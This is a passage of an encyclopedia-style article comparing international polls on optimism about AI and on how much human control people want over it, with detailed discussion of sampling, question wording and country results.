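# How attitudes to advanced AI and to human control over it differ between countries and social groups

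## What these surveys compare and how

People's views on whether artificial intelligence (AI) will do good, and on how much an AI should decide for itself, differ between countries and between groups within a country. Polling organisations have closely followed views on whether AI will do good since the early 2020s. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of data on AI, puts the countries of Southeast Asia among the most optimistic and those of Europe and North America among the more sceptical. Researchers have studied views on how much an AI should decide for itself much less.

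AI optimism is the belief or feeling, as measured by a survey question, that AI will on balance do good. Control preference is how much a person wants humans, rather than the AI, to decide what an AI does and what happens to its output. An AI has autonomy to the extent that it can act or decide without a human approving each step, and people who hand it a decision are delegating. Much of the published evidence cannot show whether optimists want less human control, because the pollsters asked only about optimism or only about control.

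### Four things a survey can measure

Most polls measure optimism. In June 2026 Pew Research Center (2026), an American research organisation, asked 3,488 US adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Nine percent were more excited than concerned, 52% more concerned than excited, and 37% felt both equally. Respondents to the World Values Survey, an academic survey of beliefs in many countries, instead judge whether AI is good or bad for humanity. A person could dislike having AI in daily life and still think it will cure diseases, so people and countries may rank differently on the two questions.

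The same person can also be both hopeful and worried about AI. Ipsos, an international polling company, surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in spring 2025. According to Stanford HAI, 59% agreed that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks, and 52% agreed that such products make them nervous. Those shares add up to 111%, so at least one respondent in ten must have agreed with both statements. Gallup, another polling company, found the same mix of feelings when it tested questions on 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, by Lau and Nugroho, reports that participants resisted choosing between "more hopeful" and "more worried". One woman in India put herself at 70% hopeful and 30% worried. A British participant felt safe personally but feared for people early in their careers. Gallup replaced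 the choice with a separate yes/no question for each feeling.

A second attitude is willingness to use AI, which people can have even if they have a low opinion of its effects. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) gives the example of someone who uses AI at work but worries that employers will use it to eliminate jobs.

Willingness to hand AI a decision is also distinct from confidence in its ability. A patient may believe that a program diagnoses accurately and still refuse to have it as a doctor. *Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accepting AI from delegating to it, but its survey questions mix the two. It measures willingness to delegate with four statements. Two begin "I would use" (a chatbot for a minor mental health problem, an AI companion for daily tasks) and two begin "I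 would let" (an AI teach my child, an AI doctor diagnose me). Respondents in 35 countries agreed more often with the "use" statements than with the "let" statements. This may be due to the wording or to the higher stakes of having an AI teacher or doctor, and the survey design cannot separate the two explanations.

Finally, people may want an AI to be a tool under their control, a partner, or an independent agent with its own purposes. *I Am What I Am* (2022) studies the functions in which people think AI should act and the relationship they would like with it. The relationship someone wants can't be inferred from how willing they are to delegate. A person may leave the heating entirely to a thermostat and still want it to be only a device, or enjoy the company of a chatbot that makes no decisions.

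Part of this division already appears in the research literature. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) take up Koenig's argument that studies of "AI acceptance" confuse three questions: whether people will use an AI system (user acceptance), whether they will hand decisions to it (delegation acceptance), and whether they judge AI desirable for society as a whole (societal acceptance). Flanders and Nungsari place the World Values Survey question nearest to societal acceptance, so AI optimism falls mostly under that heading. The kind of relationship wanted has no exact counterpart in Koenig's scheme.

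Delegation acceptance is the hardest of Koenig's three to assess, because the person affected often has no say in the delegating. A hospital may adopt a diagnostic program, or a tax office a program that picks returns to audit, without consulting the patients or taxpayers affected. People who trust the system, or the body that runs it, may feel little need to check it, while those who do not will want explanations, a way to correct mistakes and a human who is accountable for the outcome. A weak control preference in a survey may therefore reflect confidence in a hospital or a government more than a liking for autonomous machines.

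People who expect AI to do good may still want close human control over it. Marta, an invented respondent, is a pharmacist who thinks AI is good for humanity and drafts her letters with a chatbot every day. She would not let an AI change a patient's dose without her signature, and she wants it to remain a tool that the staff can overrule. These views are consistent, and she may expect good results from AI because she assumes that people like her will go on checking it. Her brother expects AI to do more harm than good by destroying jobs, yet he lets a program manage his savings because the task bores him. A poll with a single question about AI's effects would record Marta as the more favourable of the two, but it would not show that her brother gives AI more control.

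### Global polls and their samples

There are five kinds of evidence about these differences. The best known is global polls, which put the same questions to people in many countries. They show how answers differ at one moment but not why. Ipsos has run its AI poll every year since 2022. Pew covered 25 countries in 2025, and *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) presents Pew's newer survey of 37. Gallup is adding AI questions to its 2026 World Poll in more than 140 countries. Even when the questions are identical, translation and response styles (habits of answering, such as agreeing with most statements) can create differences unrelated to AI.

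How a pollster finds respondents matters as much as the questions. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection, and nobody can volunteer. Epoch AI (2026), which used this method for its American survey, explains that it reduces self-selection bias, the distortion that arises when people choose whether to take part. Such samples are expensive, particularly where few people have a telephone or a listed address. For Pew Research Center's 2025 survey, *How People Around the World View AI*, interviewers telephoned people in 13 countries, most of them wealthy, and met people face to face in ten others, including India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria.

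An online panel is a pool of people who have signed up to take surveys. In poorer countries, its members are usually more urban, more educated and better connected than the rest of the population. A survey answered online can still use a probability sample. Pew's American respondents mostly answer online, but Pew recruits them by drawing home addresses at random and inviting the people who live there.

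The makeup of a survey panel can affect the results, as in a survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. More than 80% of the employees surveyed in India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia used AI at work regularly, compared with about half in most of Europe and North America. Stanford HAI presents this finding alongside data on whole populations, in which AI use rises with national income. Both findings can be true, since one covers employees and the other covers everyone, but the Nigerian respondents were disproportionately urban and educated. The Melbourne researchers report that the differences between countries remain after they control for age and education, which is some reassurance, but this adjustment can't supply the opinions of people who are not online.

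Pollsters often sum up many countries with a median, which is the middle figure when the countries' percentages are listed from highest to lowest. In Pew's 2025 survey, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited about AI, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited than concerned. These figures add up to 92% rather than 100% because each may come from a different country. A median is also not an estimate for humanity as a whole, since India and Hungary each count once although India has well over a hundred times as many people.

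### Models of individuals, cultural comparisons and experiments

An individual-level model uses each respondent's age, education, beliefs and country together to predict that person's answer, instead of comparing national percentages. Flanders and Nungsari did this with 40,960 respondents in 24 country samples. Such a model can show which traits go with AI optimism when the others are held equal, for instance whether young people are more optimistic than older people with the same education. It cannot show which came first, since people who use AI a lot may come to like it, or people who already like it may use it more.

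Such models can also separate disagreement between countries from disagreement within them. Bautista and colleagues did this for 29 countries, using questions about losing jobs to AI, riding in a driverless car and having surgery performed by a robot. Differences between countries made up only about 5 to 7% of the variation, and the rest was between people living in the same country. Nationality is therefore a poor guide to a person's opinion, since nearly every country has large numbers of people on both sides. National gaps can still be substantial, with the share worried about jobs ranging from roughly 43% in Finland to roughly 82% in the Philippines.

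Psychologists who compare cultures usually study fewer countries and ask more questions. They may measure whether people see themselves as separate from their surroundings and acting on them, or as connected to their surroundings and shaped by them, and then test whether this correlates with the kind of AI people want. This evidence comes closest to explaining a cultural difference. However, the samples often consist of volunteers, so the results are a poor guide to the national average, and any two countries differ in many ways besides the one being measured.

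A survey experiment randomly assigns respondents to different versions of a question. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would produce, the change in the question is the cause. A conjoint experiment varies several features at once. For example, respondents might choose repeatedly between pairs of hospital AI systems that differ in accuracy, price and whether a doctor can overrule them. From these choices the researcher can estimate how much each feature matters to people, including how much accuracy they would give up to keep the doctor's veto. This is better evidence of how much people want human control than a direct question, because almost anyone can answer yes to a direct question without giving anything up. The choices are still hypothetical, though, and the results apply only to the features the researcher included.

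Experiments are also scarce. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes to AI. Nearly 60% used ordinary surveys and 12.4% used survey experiments. Only about a tenth compared several countries, and more than a quarter concerned the United States.

### Correlations between countries

The last kind of evidence treats each country as a single data point. Pew found a strong correlation between a country's income per person and the share of its people who had heard a lot about AI. Around half of people in Japan, Germany, France and the United States had, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya. Correlations like this can suggest possible explanations, but they rest on a few dozen countries at most. Rich countries also tend to be older, more educated and more urban, so it is hard to tell which of these differences matters.

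They also make it easy to commit the ecological fallacy, which is the mistake of inferring differences between individuals from differences between country averages. Suppose a pollster interviews 100 adults in each of two invented countries.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 20 | 60 |
| Optimists among graduates | 18 of 20 (90%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |
| Optimists among non-graduates | 56 of 80 (70%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
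| All optimists | 74 of 100 | 42 of 100 |

In both countries, graduates are more optimistic about AI than non-graduates, by 20 percentage points. But Country B has three times as many graduates as Country A and far fewer optimists, so someone who saw only the top and bottom rows might wrongly conclude that education makes people wary of AI. If A had as many graduates as B and nothing else changed, its optimists would rise from 74 to 82 and the gap would widen. Some difference other than education must therefore explain B's lower optimism, and the pollster could have learned this only from data on individuals.

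### Which AI the answers are about

Most questions in global surveys are about AI in daily life, AI products and services, or AI's effect "for humanity", and few are about systems far more capable than people. In the publications that Biały and colleagues reviewed, the empirical studies hardly covered artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across the whole range of mental work. Questions about the future do not necessarily measure attitudes to these more advanced systems either. The research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years (GZERO Media, 2026). That ranking alone does not show whether they feared losing their jobs or machines that nobody could control.

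Answers also depend on what respondents take "AI" to mean. In Gallup's test interviews, people generally took it to mean chatbots, and some South Africans called all of it "ChatGPT". An abstract definition confused people, so Gallup now describes AI by what people commonly do with it, such as writing text or making images, and names tools familiar in each country. This makes the answers easier to compare, but it also ties them to the products available at the time. Someone who calls AI good for humanity while thinking of a chatbot has not given an opinion on a system that could run a ministry better than its officials, or on who should be able to switch that system off.

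## Country differences in optimism about AI

In international polls, people in China, Southeast Asia, India and Nigeria are usually among the most favourable towards AI, and people in the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia among the least. Broad labels such as "Asia" and "the Global South" (the poorer and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) fit this pattern less well, because poll results differ a good deal between South Korea and Indonesia, and between Brazil and Nigeria.

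### Results of the main polls

Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, published on 2 June 2026, is the company's fifth yearly survey and covers 32 countries. Respondents say whether they agree with statements about products and services that use AI. On average, people in Asia and Latin America were more likely to see more benefits than drawbacks in these products and to be excited about them, while people in Europe and North America were more likely to be nervous. Across the 32 countries, the shares who were excited and nervous were almost equal. On average, 54% said that AI products had changed their lives in the past three to five years, and 66% expected a greater impact in the next three to five.

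In Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore, more than 80% of respondents to the 2025 Ipsos survey expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) presents this result under the heading of Southeast Asian optimism, but a clerk who expects to lose a job to AI could also expect a profound change. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025) gives better evidence of optimism. The countries where people were most excited about AI, including Thailand and Indonesia, tended to be those where most people thought it would benefit their economy.

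Pew Research Center instead asks whether people are mainly concerned about AI in daily life, mainly excited, or equally concerned and excited. In 2025, it surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April and 5,023 Americans in June. About half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were mainly concerned, compared with 16% in South Korea. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) gives 19% for India, and the website New Space Economy gives 21% for Israel.

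Excitement varied less than concern. The highest and lowest countries were 20 percentage points apart on excitement and about 34 points apart on concern. According to Gondola (2025), another website that reported the Pew results, Israel had the largest share of people who were mainly excited, at 29%, followed by South Korea and Sweden at 22% each and Nigeria at 20%. The United States had 10%, and Canada had the smallest share, at 9%. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025) report in *Concern and excitement about AI* that "equally concerned and excited" was the most common answer in 15 of the 25 countries, and "more excited than concerned" in none.

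Pew repeated the question the next year in a larger survey, interviewing more than 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June 2026, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). Concern again outweighed excitement in most countries. A Russian news summary of the survey, АПН's *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), lists Australia (53%), the United States and Brazil (52% each) and Canada (50%) as the most concerned. More people were mainly excited than mainly concerned in Israel (29% excited), Ghana (27%), Nigeria (25%), South Korea (21%) and Bangladesh (10%). In Bangladesh, fewer than one person in ten was mainly concerned and about four in five either felt both equally or gave no answer, so it would be misleading to call the country enthusiastic.

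Respondents to the 2026 survey were more pessimistic about AI's effects on jobs and inequality. АПН reports that 76% of Australians and South Koreans expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates. Americans came third with 71%, as TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) also reports, followed by Greeks (68%), Canadians and Britons (61% each) and the French (60%). Nigeria was the only country where slightly more people expected a gain in jobs (27%) than a loss (26%).

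In every country surveyed, more people thought AI would widen the gap between rich and poor than thought it would narrow it. The share expecting a wider gap was highest in South Korea (54%), Australia (52%) and the United States (46%). In most countries no more than 10% expected the gap to narrow, and the highest figure was 24%, in Pakistan.

Less than a week after Pew's report, Gallup published results that seem to contradict it. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism outweighs concern across 37 countries, although worry is high in Western ones. In 34 of the 37, more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). The contrast is probably due partly to the questions, since Gallup designed its questions to record hope and worry separately, while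 Pew asks which is stronger. The results for these 37 countries are probably the first from Gallup's World Poll, which measures attitudes to AI in partnership with Microsoft (Lau and Nugroho). Both Pew and Gallup find that Western countries are relatively worried.

In Public First's survey of 15 countries, published in June 2026, the United States and Canada again ranked lowest, with the most negative balance of answers on whether AI would make society better or worse. GZERO Media reports that people in advanced economies were generally the most pessimistic, and that their fears of AI replacing white-collar and entry-level jobs were especially acute. Across the whole survey, respondents also often worried about misuse and about losing control of advanced AI systems, and many described scenarios in which AI "takes control".

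The University of Melbourne and KPMG found high rates of AI use at work in India, China and Nigeria, which fits the same pattern, although people may use AI without approving of it. YouGov polled nine Western countries in August 2025 about AI in general and its effects in 17 areas of life. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) reports how many members of Gen Z, the generation born from the late 1990s onwards, call the dangers of AI "very serious". The table shows Pew's figures for ten countries beside a result from another question or another pollster.

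| Country | Mainly concerned about AI in daily life (Pew) | Another result |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 53% (2026) | 66% expect AI to destroy more jobs than it creates (YouGov, 2025) |
| United States | 52% (2026) | 25% view AI favourably, 38–39% unfavourably (YouGov, 2025) |
| Brazil | 52% (2026) | Latin Americans are more likely than average to be excited about AI products (Ipsos, 2026) |
| Canada | 50% (2026) | Among the two most negative of 15 countries on AI's effect on society (GZERO Media, 2026) |
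| Italy | 50% (2025) | Slightly more people see a good than a bad effect on job security so far (YouGov, 2025) |
| Nigeria | Under 25% (2026) | 27% expect AI to create more jobs than it destroys, 26% the reverse (АПН, 2026) |
| Israel | 21% (2025) | 29% mainly excited (АПН, 2026) |
| India | 19% (2025) | 40% of Gen Z call AI's dangers "very serious" (GlobeScan, 2026) |
| South Korea | 16% (2025) | 76% expect AI to destroy more jobs than it creates (АПН, 2026) |
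| China | Not in the 2025 survey | 13% of Gen Z call AI's dangers "very serious" (GlobeScan, 2026) |

The two columns agree on whether the United States, Canada and Australia are optimistic or pessimistic about AI. They disagree on Brazil, Italy, India and South Korea, so a writer could cite a poll to describe any of these four countries either way.

### English-speaking countries and Western Europe

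"The West" is also too broad a category. YouGov surveyed nine countries and found that the four English-speaking ones (Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States) were consistently more negative about AI than the other five (Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain). Spaniards were the most positive, with 37% holding a positive view and 21% a negative one. In Britain and the United States, only 25% were positive and 38 to 39% were negative. In every country, between 33% and 40% had neither a positive nor a negative view.

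The division was sharper when YouGov asked whether AI would bring more benefits than drawbacks. Between 25% and 28% of people in the four English-speaking countries expected more benefits, compared with 42% of Danes and 49% of Spaniards. Between 31% and 36% in the English-speaking countries expected more drawbacks, compared with 14% to 27% in the Western European countries.

The most common answer in all nine countries was that AI would destroy more jobs than it creates, but the share who said so ranged from 45% to 66%, with Britain and Australia joint highest. Only 16 to 27% of those in work were worried about their current job. In the English-speaking countries, 33 to 36% were worried about their future careers, compared with 21 to 28% in the others.

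YouGov also asked what effect AI had had so far, and calculated a net score for each area by subtracting the negative answers from the positive ones. In all nine countries, scores were positive for healthcare and medicine (+21 to +50) and the convenience of everyday activities (+17 to +52), and negative for news and the media, national democracy, and peace and security. The countries differed most on job security, which scored −56 in Britain, +6 in Italy and +10 in Spain. Italians and Spaniards saw little damage to job security so far, even though the most common expectation in both countries was that more jobs would disappear than be created. The countries also differed on creative culture, which scored −25 in Britain, +17 in Italy and +30 in Spain.

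Western Europeans also differ in the benefits they see in AI. Germans gave AI a net score of +43 for its effect on transport and +39 for its effect on fighting crime. No other country gave more than +26 for transport or +14 for fighting crime.

Different levels of use probably do not explain much of the divide. Across the nine countries, 54% to 71% of people had used AI for personal purposes, and 11% to 19% did so daily. The countries also gave similar answers to the one question about catastrophe. When YouGov asked for the three most likely causes of human extinction, 9% to 16% of people included robots or AI, while 53% to 65% included nuclear war. Britons and Americans may dislike AI's effects on work and culture without being much more afraid than Spaniards that it will wipe out humanity.

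Pew's results only partly support the division between English-speaking countries and Western Europe. Three of the four most concerned countries in 2026 were English-speaking, and in 2025 the share of people who were mainly excited was more than twice as high in Sweden as in the United States or Canada. But Italy tied with the United States for the most concern in 2025, and Greece was close behind. Britain and France also had almost identical figures on jobs in 2026. The claim that English-speaking countries are gloomier therefore holds well for general judgements of AI in YouGov's nine countries, but less well across all kinds of worry or across Europe as a whole.

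The English language itself also cannot explain the pessimism about AI in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States. English is an official language in Nigeria, India and Ghana too, where Pew found low concern or relatively high excitement. The four pessimistic countries must share some other cause, or have several different ones.

### Differences within Asia

**South Korea** is the clearest case of a country whose attitudes to AI a single number would misrepresent. In 2025 it had the lowest share of mainly concerned people in Pew's survey, and in 2026 more South Koreans were still excited than concerned. Yet they were joint first in expecting job losses and first in expecting AI to widen the gap between rich and poor. Many must therefore expect AI to destroy jobs without being mainly concerned about it. They may think that the benefits will make up for the losses, or that the losses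 will fall on others. They may also consider AI necessary for a country that depends on its technology industries. Pew's questions do not distinguish between these explanations. Poushter and colleagues also found that 39% of South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little.

**Japan** is also rich, and more than half of its adults told Pew in 2026 that they had heard or read a lot about AI. But Stanford HAI's summary of the Ipsos results for 2025 contrasts Japan with Indonesia and China, where agreement with the statements about AI was very high. Japan is also one of the countries where Pew found a marked rise in concern among young adults. Wealth and long familiarity with advanced technology do not seem to be enough to make a public enthusiastic about AI.

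Singapore is another wealthy country, but its answers to the Ipsos question about profound change are similar to those of its poorer neighbours Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. In a separate YouGov poll about AI's growing role in everyday life over the next decade, *AI's rise sparks more caution than optimism across 17 markets*, 27% of Singaporeans described their feeling as "cautious", compared with 22% of all respondents. In Hong Kong 33% were optimistic, the highest share in the 17 markets and about twice the overall figure of 16%.

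**Indonesia** shows that a public can be both enthusiastic and cautious about AI. It is among the countries most excited about AI in the Ipsos survey, and it had the largest share of "cautious" people in the 17-market YouGov poll, at 34%. In GlobeScan's polling, 39% of young Indonesians said the dangers of AI are "very serious", almost the same share as in the United States. People can be cautious without being pessimistic, so a poll that offers "cautious" as an answer will pick up reservations that a question about benefits and drawbacks will miss.

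**China** is the most consistently favourable towards AI of these countries in the available polls. Agreement that AI has more benefits than drawbacks was already high there in 2022 and has risen since. Among young Chinese, 13% called AI's dangers "very serious", about a third of the American figure. Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries did not include China, so it has no Chinese figure to compare with those for South Korea and India.

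In Pew's 2025 survey, only 19% of people in **India** were mainly concerned about AI, but few had heard or read a lot about it. Among young Indians in GlobeScan's survey, 40% called the dangers of AI "very serious", the highest share of any country, level with the United States. The polls do not contradict each other, because they asked different questions of different age groups, but they make it doubtful that the low concern in Pew's survey reflects a settled judgement that AI is safe.

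### Brazil, Nigeria and the Global South

Brazil and Nigeria are near opposite ends of Pew's surveys on attitudes to AI, though both are large middle-income countries of the kind writers often have in mind when they describe enthusiasm in the Global South. Brazil was among the five most concerned countries in 2025 and was as concerned as the United States in 2026. In Nigeria, a quarter of adults were mainly excited in 2026, more than were concerned.

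Nigeria ranked first in optimism about jobs, but only 27% of Nigerians expected a net gain, while 26% expected a net loss and nearly half chose neither. The one-point difference is well within sampling error. Nigeria stands out because so few people there expected losses. The share expecting losses was almost three times as high in Australia and South Korea.

Latin Americans appear more optimistic about AI in the Ipsos survey than Brazilians do in Pew's. People in one country can be pessimistic even if their region is optimistic on average, and the pollsters also word their questions differently and reach different people. Present evidence better supports the claim that Latin Americans often expect benefits from AI products than the claim that Brazilians feel good about AI in their lives.

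Attitudes also vary within Africa. Ghana and Nigeria are among the few countries where Pew found that people excited about AI outnumber those concerned about it, but 39% of young South Africans told GlobeScan that AI's dangers are "very serious", close to the American share. In South Asia, Pakistan had the largest share of people who expect AI to reduce the gap between rich and poor, but that was only about a quarter of the public, and more people there expected AI to widen it.

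National income separates optimistic countries from worried ones somewhat better than these geographical labels do. In the 2026 Pew survey by Lippert and colleagues, concern was especially widespread in high-income countries. Israel and South Korea are clear exceptions, with high incomes but less concern, as is Brazil, where concern was widespread despite lower income.

### Changes since 2022

A trend is only meaningful if a pollster has repeated the same question. The longest such series is from the US, where Pew first asked about concern and excitement in 2021. The Living Library's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* reproduces Pew's results.

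| United States | Mainly excited | Both equally | Mainly concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 45% | 37% |
| 2022 | 15% | 46% | 38% |
| 2023 | 10% | 36% | 52% |
| 2024 | 11% | 38% | 51% |
| 2025 | 10% | 38% | 50% |
| 2026 | 9% | 37% | 52% |

Almost all of the change in Americans' views came between 2022 and 2023, the first full year in which people could use ChatGPT. The concerned share rose by 14 points, while the middle group shrank by ten and the excited group by five. Since then, no figure has moved by more than two points from its 2023 level. The 2026 survey has a margin of error of 1.8 points, so the apparent rise in concern from 50% to 52% in the last year may be due to chance.

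Ipsos found a similar pattern internationally, with attitudes shifting suddenly between its 2022 and 2023 surveys and changing little afterwards. Even so, the average share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Such averages can also shift because the list of countries changes. Ipsos covered 30 countries in 2025 and 32 in 2026. If two new countries each had 40% agreement and nothing changed in the other 30, the average would fall from 59% to about 58%.

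Figures for single countries avoid this problem. Stanford HAI reports that between 2022 and 2025, agreement that AI has more benefits than drawbacks rose by 12 percentage points in Germany, 10 in France, 9 in China and 5 in Britain. Germany came three points closer to China and France one point closer, while Britain fell four points further behind. These changes in the gaps are much less certain than the rises themselves. Ipsos surveyed an average of about 770 people per country in 2025, and with samples of that size, chance alone could change the gap between two countries by roughly seven points from one survey to another. The rises in Germany and France are too large to plausibly be due to chance, but there is no good evidence that Europe is catching up with China. The rises are also compatible with growing concern in the United States, because Ipsos asks about AI products and Pew asks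 about AI in daily life.

Pew's two international surveys allow a comparison over one year, from 2025 to 2026. The mainly concerned share rose in two of the more concerned countries, from 49% to 53% in Australia and from 48% to 52% in Brazil. The mainly excited share rose from 20% to 25% in Nigeria, one of the most excited countries, but stayed at 29% in Israel and slipped from 22% to 21% in South Korea. Pew surveyed an average of about 1,200 people per country outside the United States in 2025. With samples of that size, a figure near 50% can move by about four points through chance. The Australian and Brazilian changes are therefore borderline, and the Nigerian one is only a little more secure.

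Pew describes concern as growing "in some places". According to АПН, the recent growth came from young adults, most noticeably in Poland, Sweden, Brazil, Japan and Australia. These five countries have little in common in region, income or language.

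## How comparable the answers are between countries

Some of the gap between enthusiastic and worried countries comes from how pollsters collect opinions. In different countries they reach different kinds of people, offer different answer options, and treat people who have never heard of AI differently. Respondents also differ in how readily they agree with a statement or criticise something their government promotes. Several of these problems probably make poorer countries look keener on AI than they are, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gap between countries like Nigeria and Canada.

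### Who the pollsters reach

For its 2026 survey, Ipsos questioned 23,532 adults, about 1,000 each in larger markets such as Brazil, China and India and about 500 each in others, including Indonesia, Thailand and South Africa. It interviews people through its online platform, which in India means that the results reflect a "higher socio economic class" and "a more urban centric view", according to Suresh Ramalingam, the head of its Indian business (Ipsos, 2026).

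These respondents differ greatly from other Indians. In the Ipsos survey, 82% said they understood what AI is. When Pew Research Center interviewed Indians face to face a year earlier, fewer than half said they had heard or read anything about AI (14% a lot and 32% a little). In the United States, 95% had heard at least a little, and an online sample there is much closer to the general public.

Pew's results also suggest that online panels probably overstate optimism about AI in poor countries. Pew found more excitement about AI among people who are online nearly all the time, and generally more concern among people with less education. An online panel in a poor country includes too many people who are constantly online and too few with less education. The error should be smaller in rich countries, where nearly everyone is online, so online polls tend to exaggerate the difference in optimism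 between poor and rich countries.

Another weakness of panels that anyone can join is that some members answer carelessly or insincerely. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) gives an extreme example. In one such poll, one in five Americans under 30 called the Holocaust a myth, compared with 3% when Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel.

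Probability samples can also be biased, because many people don't take part. According to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2025), 88% of the American panel members invited to the June 2025 survey responded, but the response rate was 3% when counting people who never joined the panel or dropped out of it. Pew weights the answers so that the sample matches the population on known characteristics, but this helps only if people who refuse think like people with the same characteristics who accept.

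Pew's methods also vary between countries. Brazilians, Indians and Nigerians answer an interviewer in person, while most Americans answer on a screen. People tend to give more agreeable answers to an interviewer, which could lower the recorded concern in countries surveyed in person. This effect cannot have been large in Brazil, which was among the most concerned countries in the survey.

Telephone surveys are a compromise between the two methods, and can reach people who have no internet connection. For the United Nations Development Programme's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025), the polling agency GeoPoll telephoned about 1,000 people in each of 19 countries, including China and Russia, and used online panels recruited by probability methods in Germany and the United States. In some countries it dialled random numbers and filled quotas for age, gender and education.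 Quotas ensure that the sample includes enough older women, for example, but the older women who stay on the line may still differ from those who hang up.

### What answers they offer

The answer options a survey offers can change its result by more than the difference between two countries. Roser compared five American surveys, all using probability samples. In Pew's 2026 survey, which offers "equally concerned and excited" as a middle answer, 9% of Americans gave a positive answer. In a Quinnipiac University poll from the same year, 34% expected AI to do more good than harm and 55% expected the reverse. The positive share differed by 25 percentage points between these two American surveys, while the most and least excited of the 25 countries in Pew's 2025 survey were 20 points apart. Negative views still outnumbered positive ones in all five American surveys.

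A middle answer also affects results more in some countries than in others. The table gives Pew's 2025 results for 11 countries. The last column leaves out everyone who chose the middle answer or didn't answer, and shows what share of the rest were mainly excited.

| Country | Mainly concerned | Both equally | Mainly excited | No answer | Excited, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
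| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 1% | 58% |
| Israel | 21% | 34% | 29% | 16% | 58% |
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 26% | 46% |
| Nigeria | 24% | 36% | 20% | 20% | 45% |
| Sweden | 31% | 45% | 22% | 2% | 42% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% | 1% | 37% |
| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% | 1% | 36% |
| Indonesia | 32% | 49% | 14% | 5% | 30% |
| Brazil | 48% | 37% | 10% | 5% | 17% |
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 2% | 17% |
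| Canada | 45% | 45% | 9% | 1% | 17% |

In Pew's survey, South Korea and Israel rank as the most positive countries and the United States and Canada as the least, whether or not the middle answer is counted. India's low level of concern is weaker evidence of a positive attitude, because a quarter of Indians gave no answer and only 16% were mainly excited, the same as in Japan. Indonesia is among the most excited countries in the Ipsos surveys, but in Pew's its people were less excited than Germans or Swedes. Ipsos asks Indonesians online whether AI products excite them, while Pew asks them in person whether their excitement outweighs their concern. Either the interview method or the question could explain the contrast.

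Gallup asks separate yes/no questions about feelings, such as happy, sad or worried, so respondents don't have to choose a side. It adopted these questions after test interviews that showed how mixed one person's feelings can be. Lau and Nugroho describe a South African who was proud of ChatGPT, which he called his company's 15th employee, but uneasy about job losses in his country and afraid that AI "is gonna kill us". An Indian participant thought AI might improve in the future but was dangerous now.

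The choice between the two kinds of question can reverse a result, as an invented country of 100 adults shows. Twenty have only positive feelings about AI, 15 have only negative ones, 55 have both and ten have neither. On Gallup's question, 75 report a positive feeling and 70 a negative one, so positive feelings lead. Suppose that on Pew's question, 30 of the 55 with mixed feelings choose the middle answer, 20 say they are more concerned and five say they are more excited. Concern then leads excitement by 35 to 25, although nobody has changed their mind. A similar effect may explain the apparent conflict between Pew's 2026 results and the Gallup results that Chalfant reports. The two pollsters may also have surveyed different countries, which could account for part of the difference.

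### Brazil

Brazil ranks among the countries most worried about AI in one survey and among the most positive in another. In Pew's 2025 survey, 48% of Brazilians were mainly concerned and 10% mainly excited. In Public First's 2026 survey, only Nigeria, Vietnam and India had a more favourable balance of views than Brazil on AI's effect on society, according to Zhang and Johnson's GZERO Media article *AI becomes a top global concern*.

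Pew surveyed Brazil again in the first half of 2026 and found that concern had risen to 52%, so a change in opinion between the two surveys is not the reason.

Part of the contrast between Brazil's results in the two surveys comes from the choice of countries. Eight of the 15 countries in Public First's survey are advanced economies, where people were generally the most pessimistic, so a developing country with average results for that group would still rank in the more optimistic half. Brazil ranked fourth of the seven developing countries. Even so, Brazilians were more positive than Indonesians, Mexicans and South Africans in Public First's survey, but more concerned than all three in Pew's, by at least 13 points. Pew interviewed people face to face in all four countries, so its interview method does not explain why Brazil stands out.

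Differences between the questions may explain more of the gap between the two polls. A Brazilian who expects AI to bring economic growth but fears fraud or losing a job could give Public First a positive answer and Pew a worried one. The samples may differ too. Only 22% of Brazilians had heard a lot about AI in 2025, and the share was 34% among those under 35 but 13% among those aged 50 and over. If Public First used an online panel, as many pollsters do for such surveys, it probably over-represented young and well-informed people. One pollster would have to ask the same Brazilians both questions to separate these explanations. Until then, the Brazilian results are weak evidence for or against enthusiasm about AI in the Global South.

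### People who have not heard of AI

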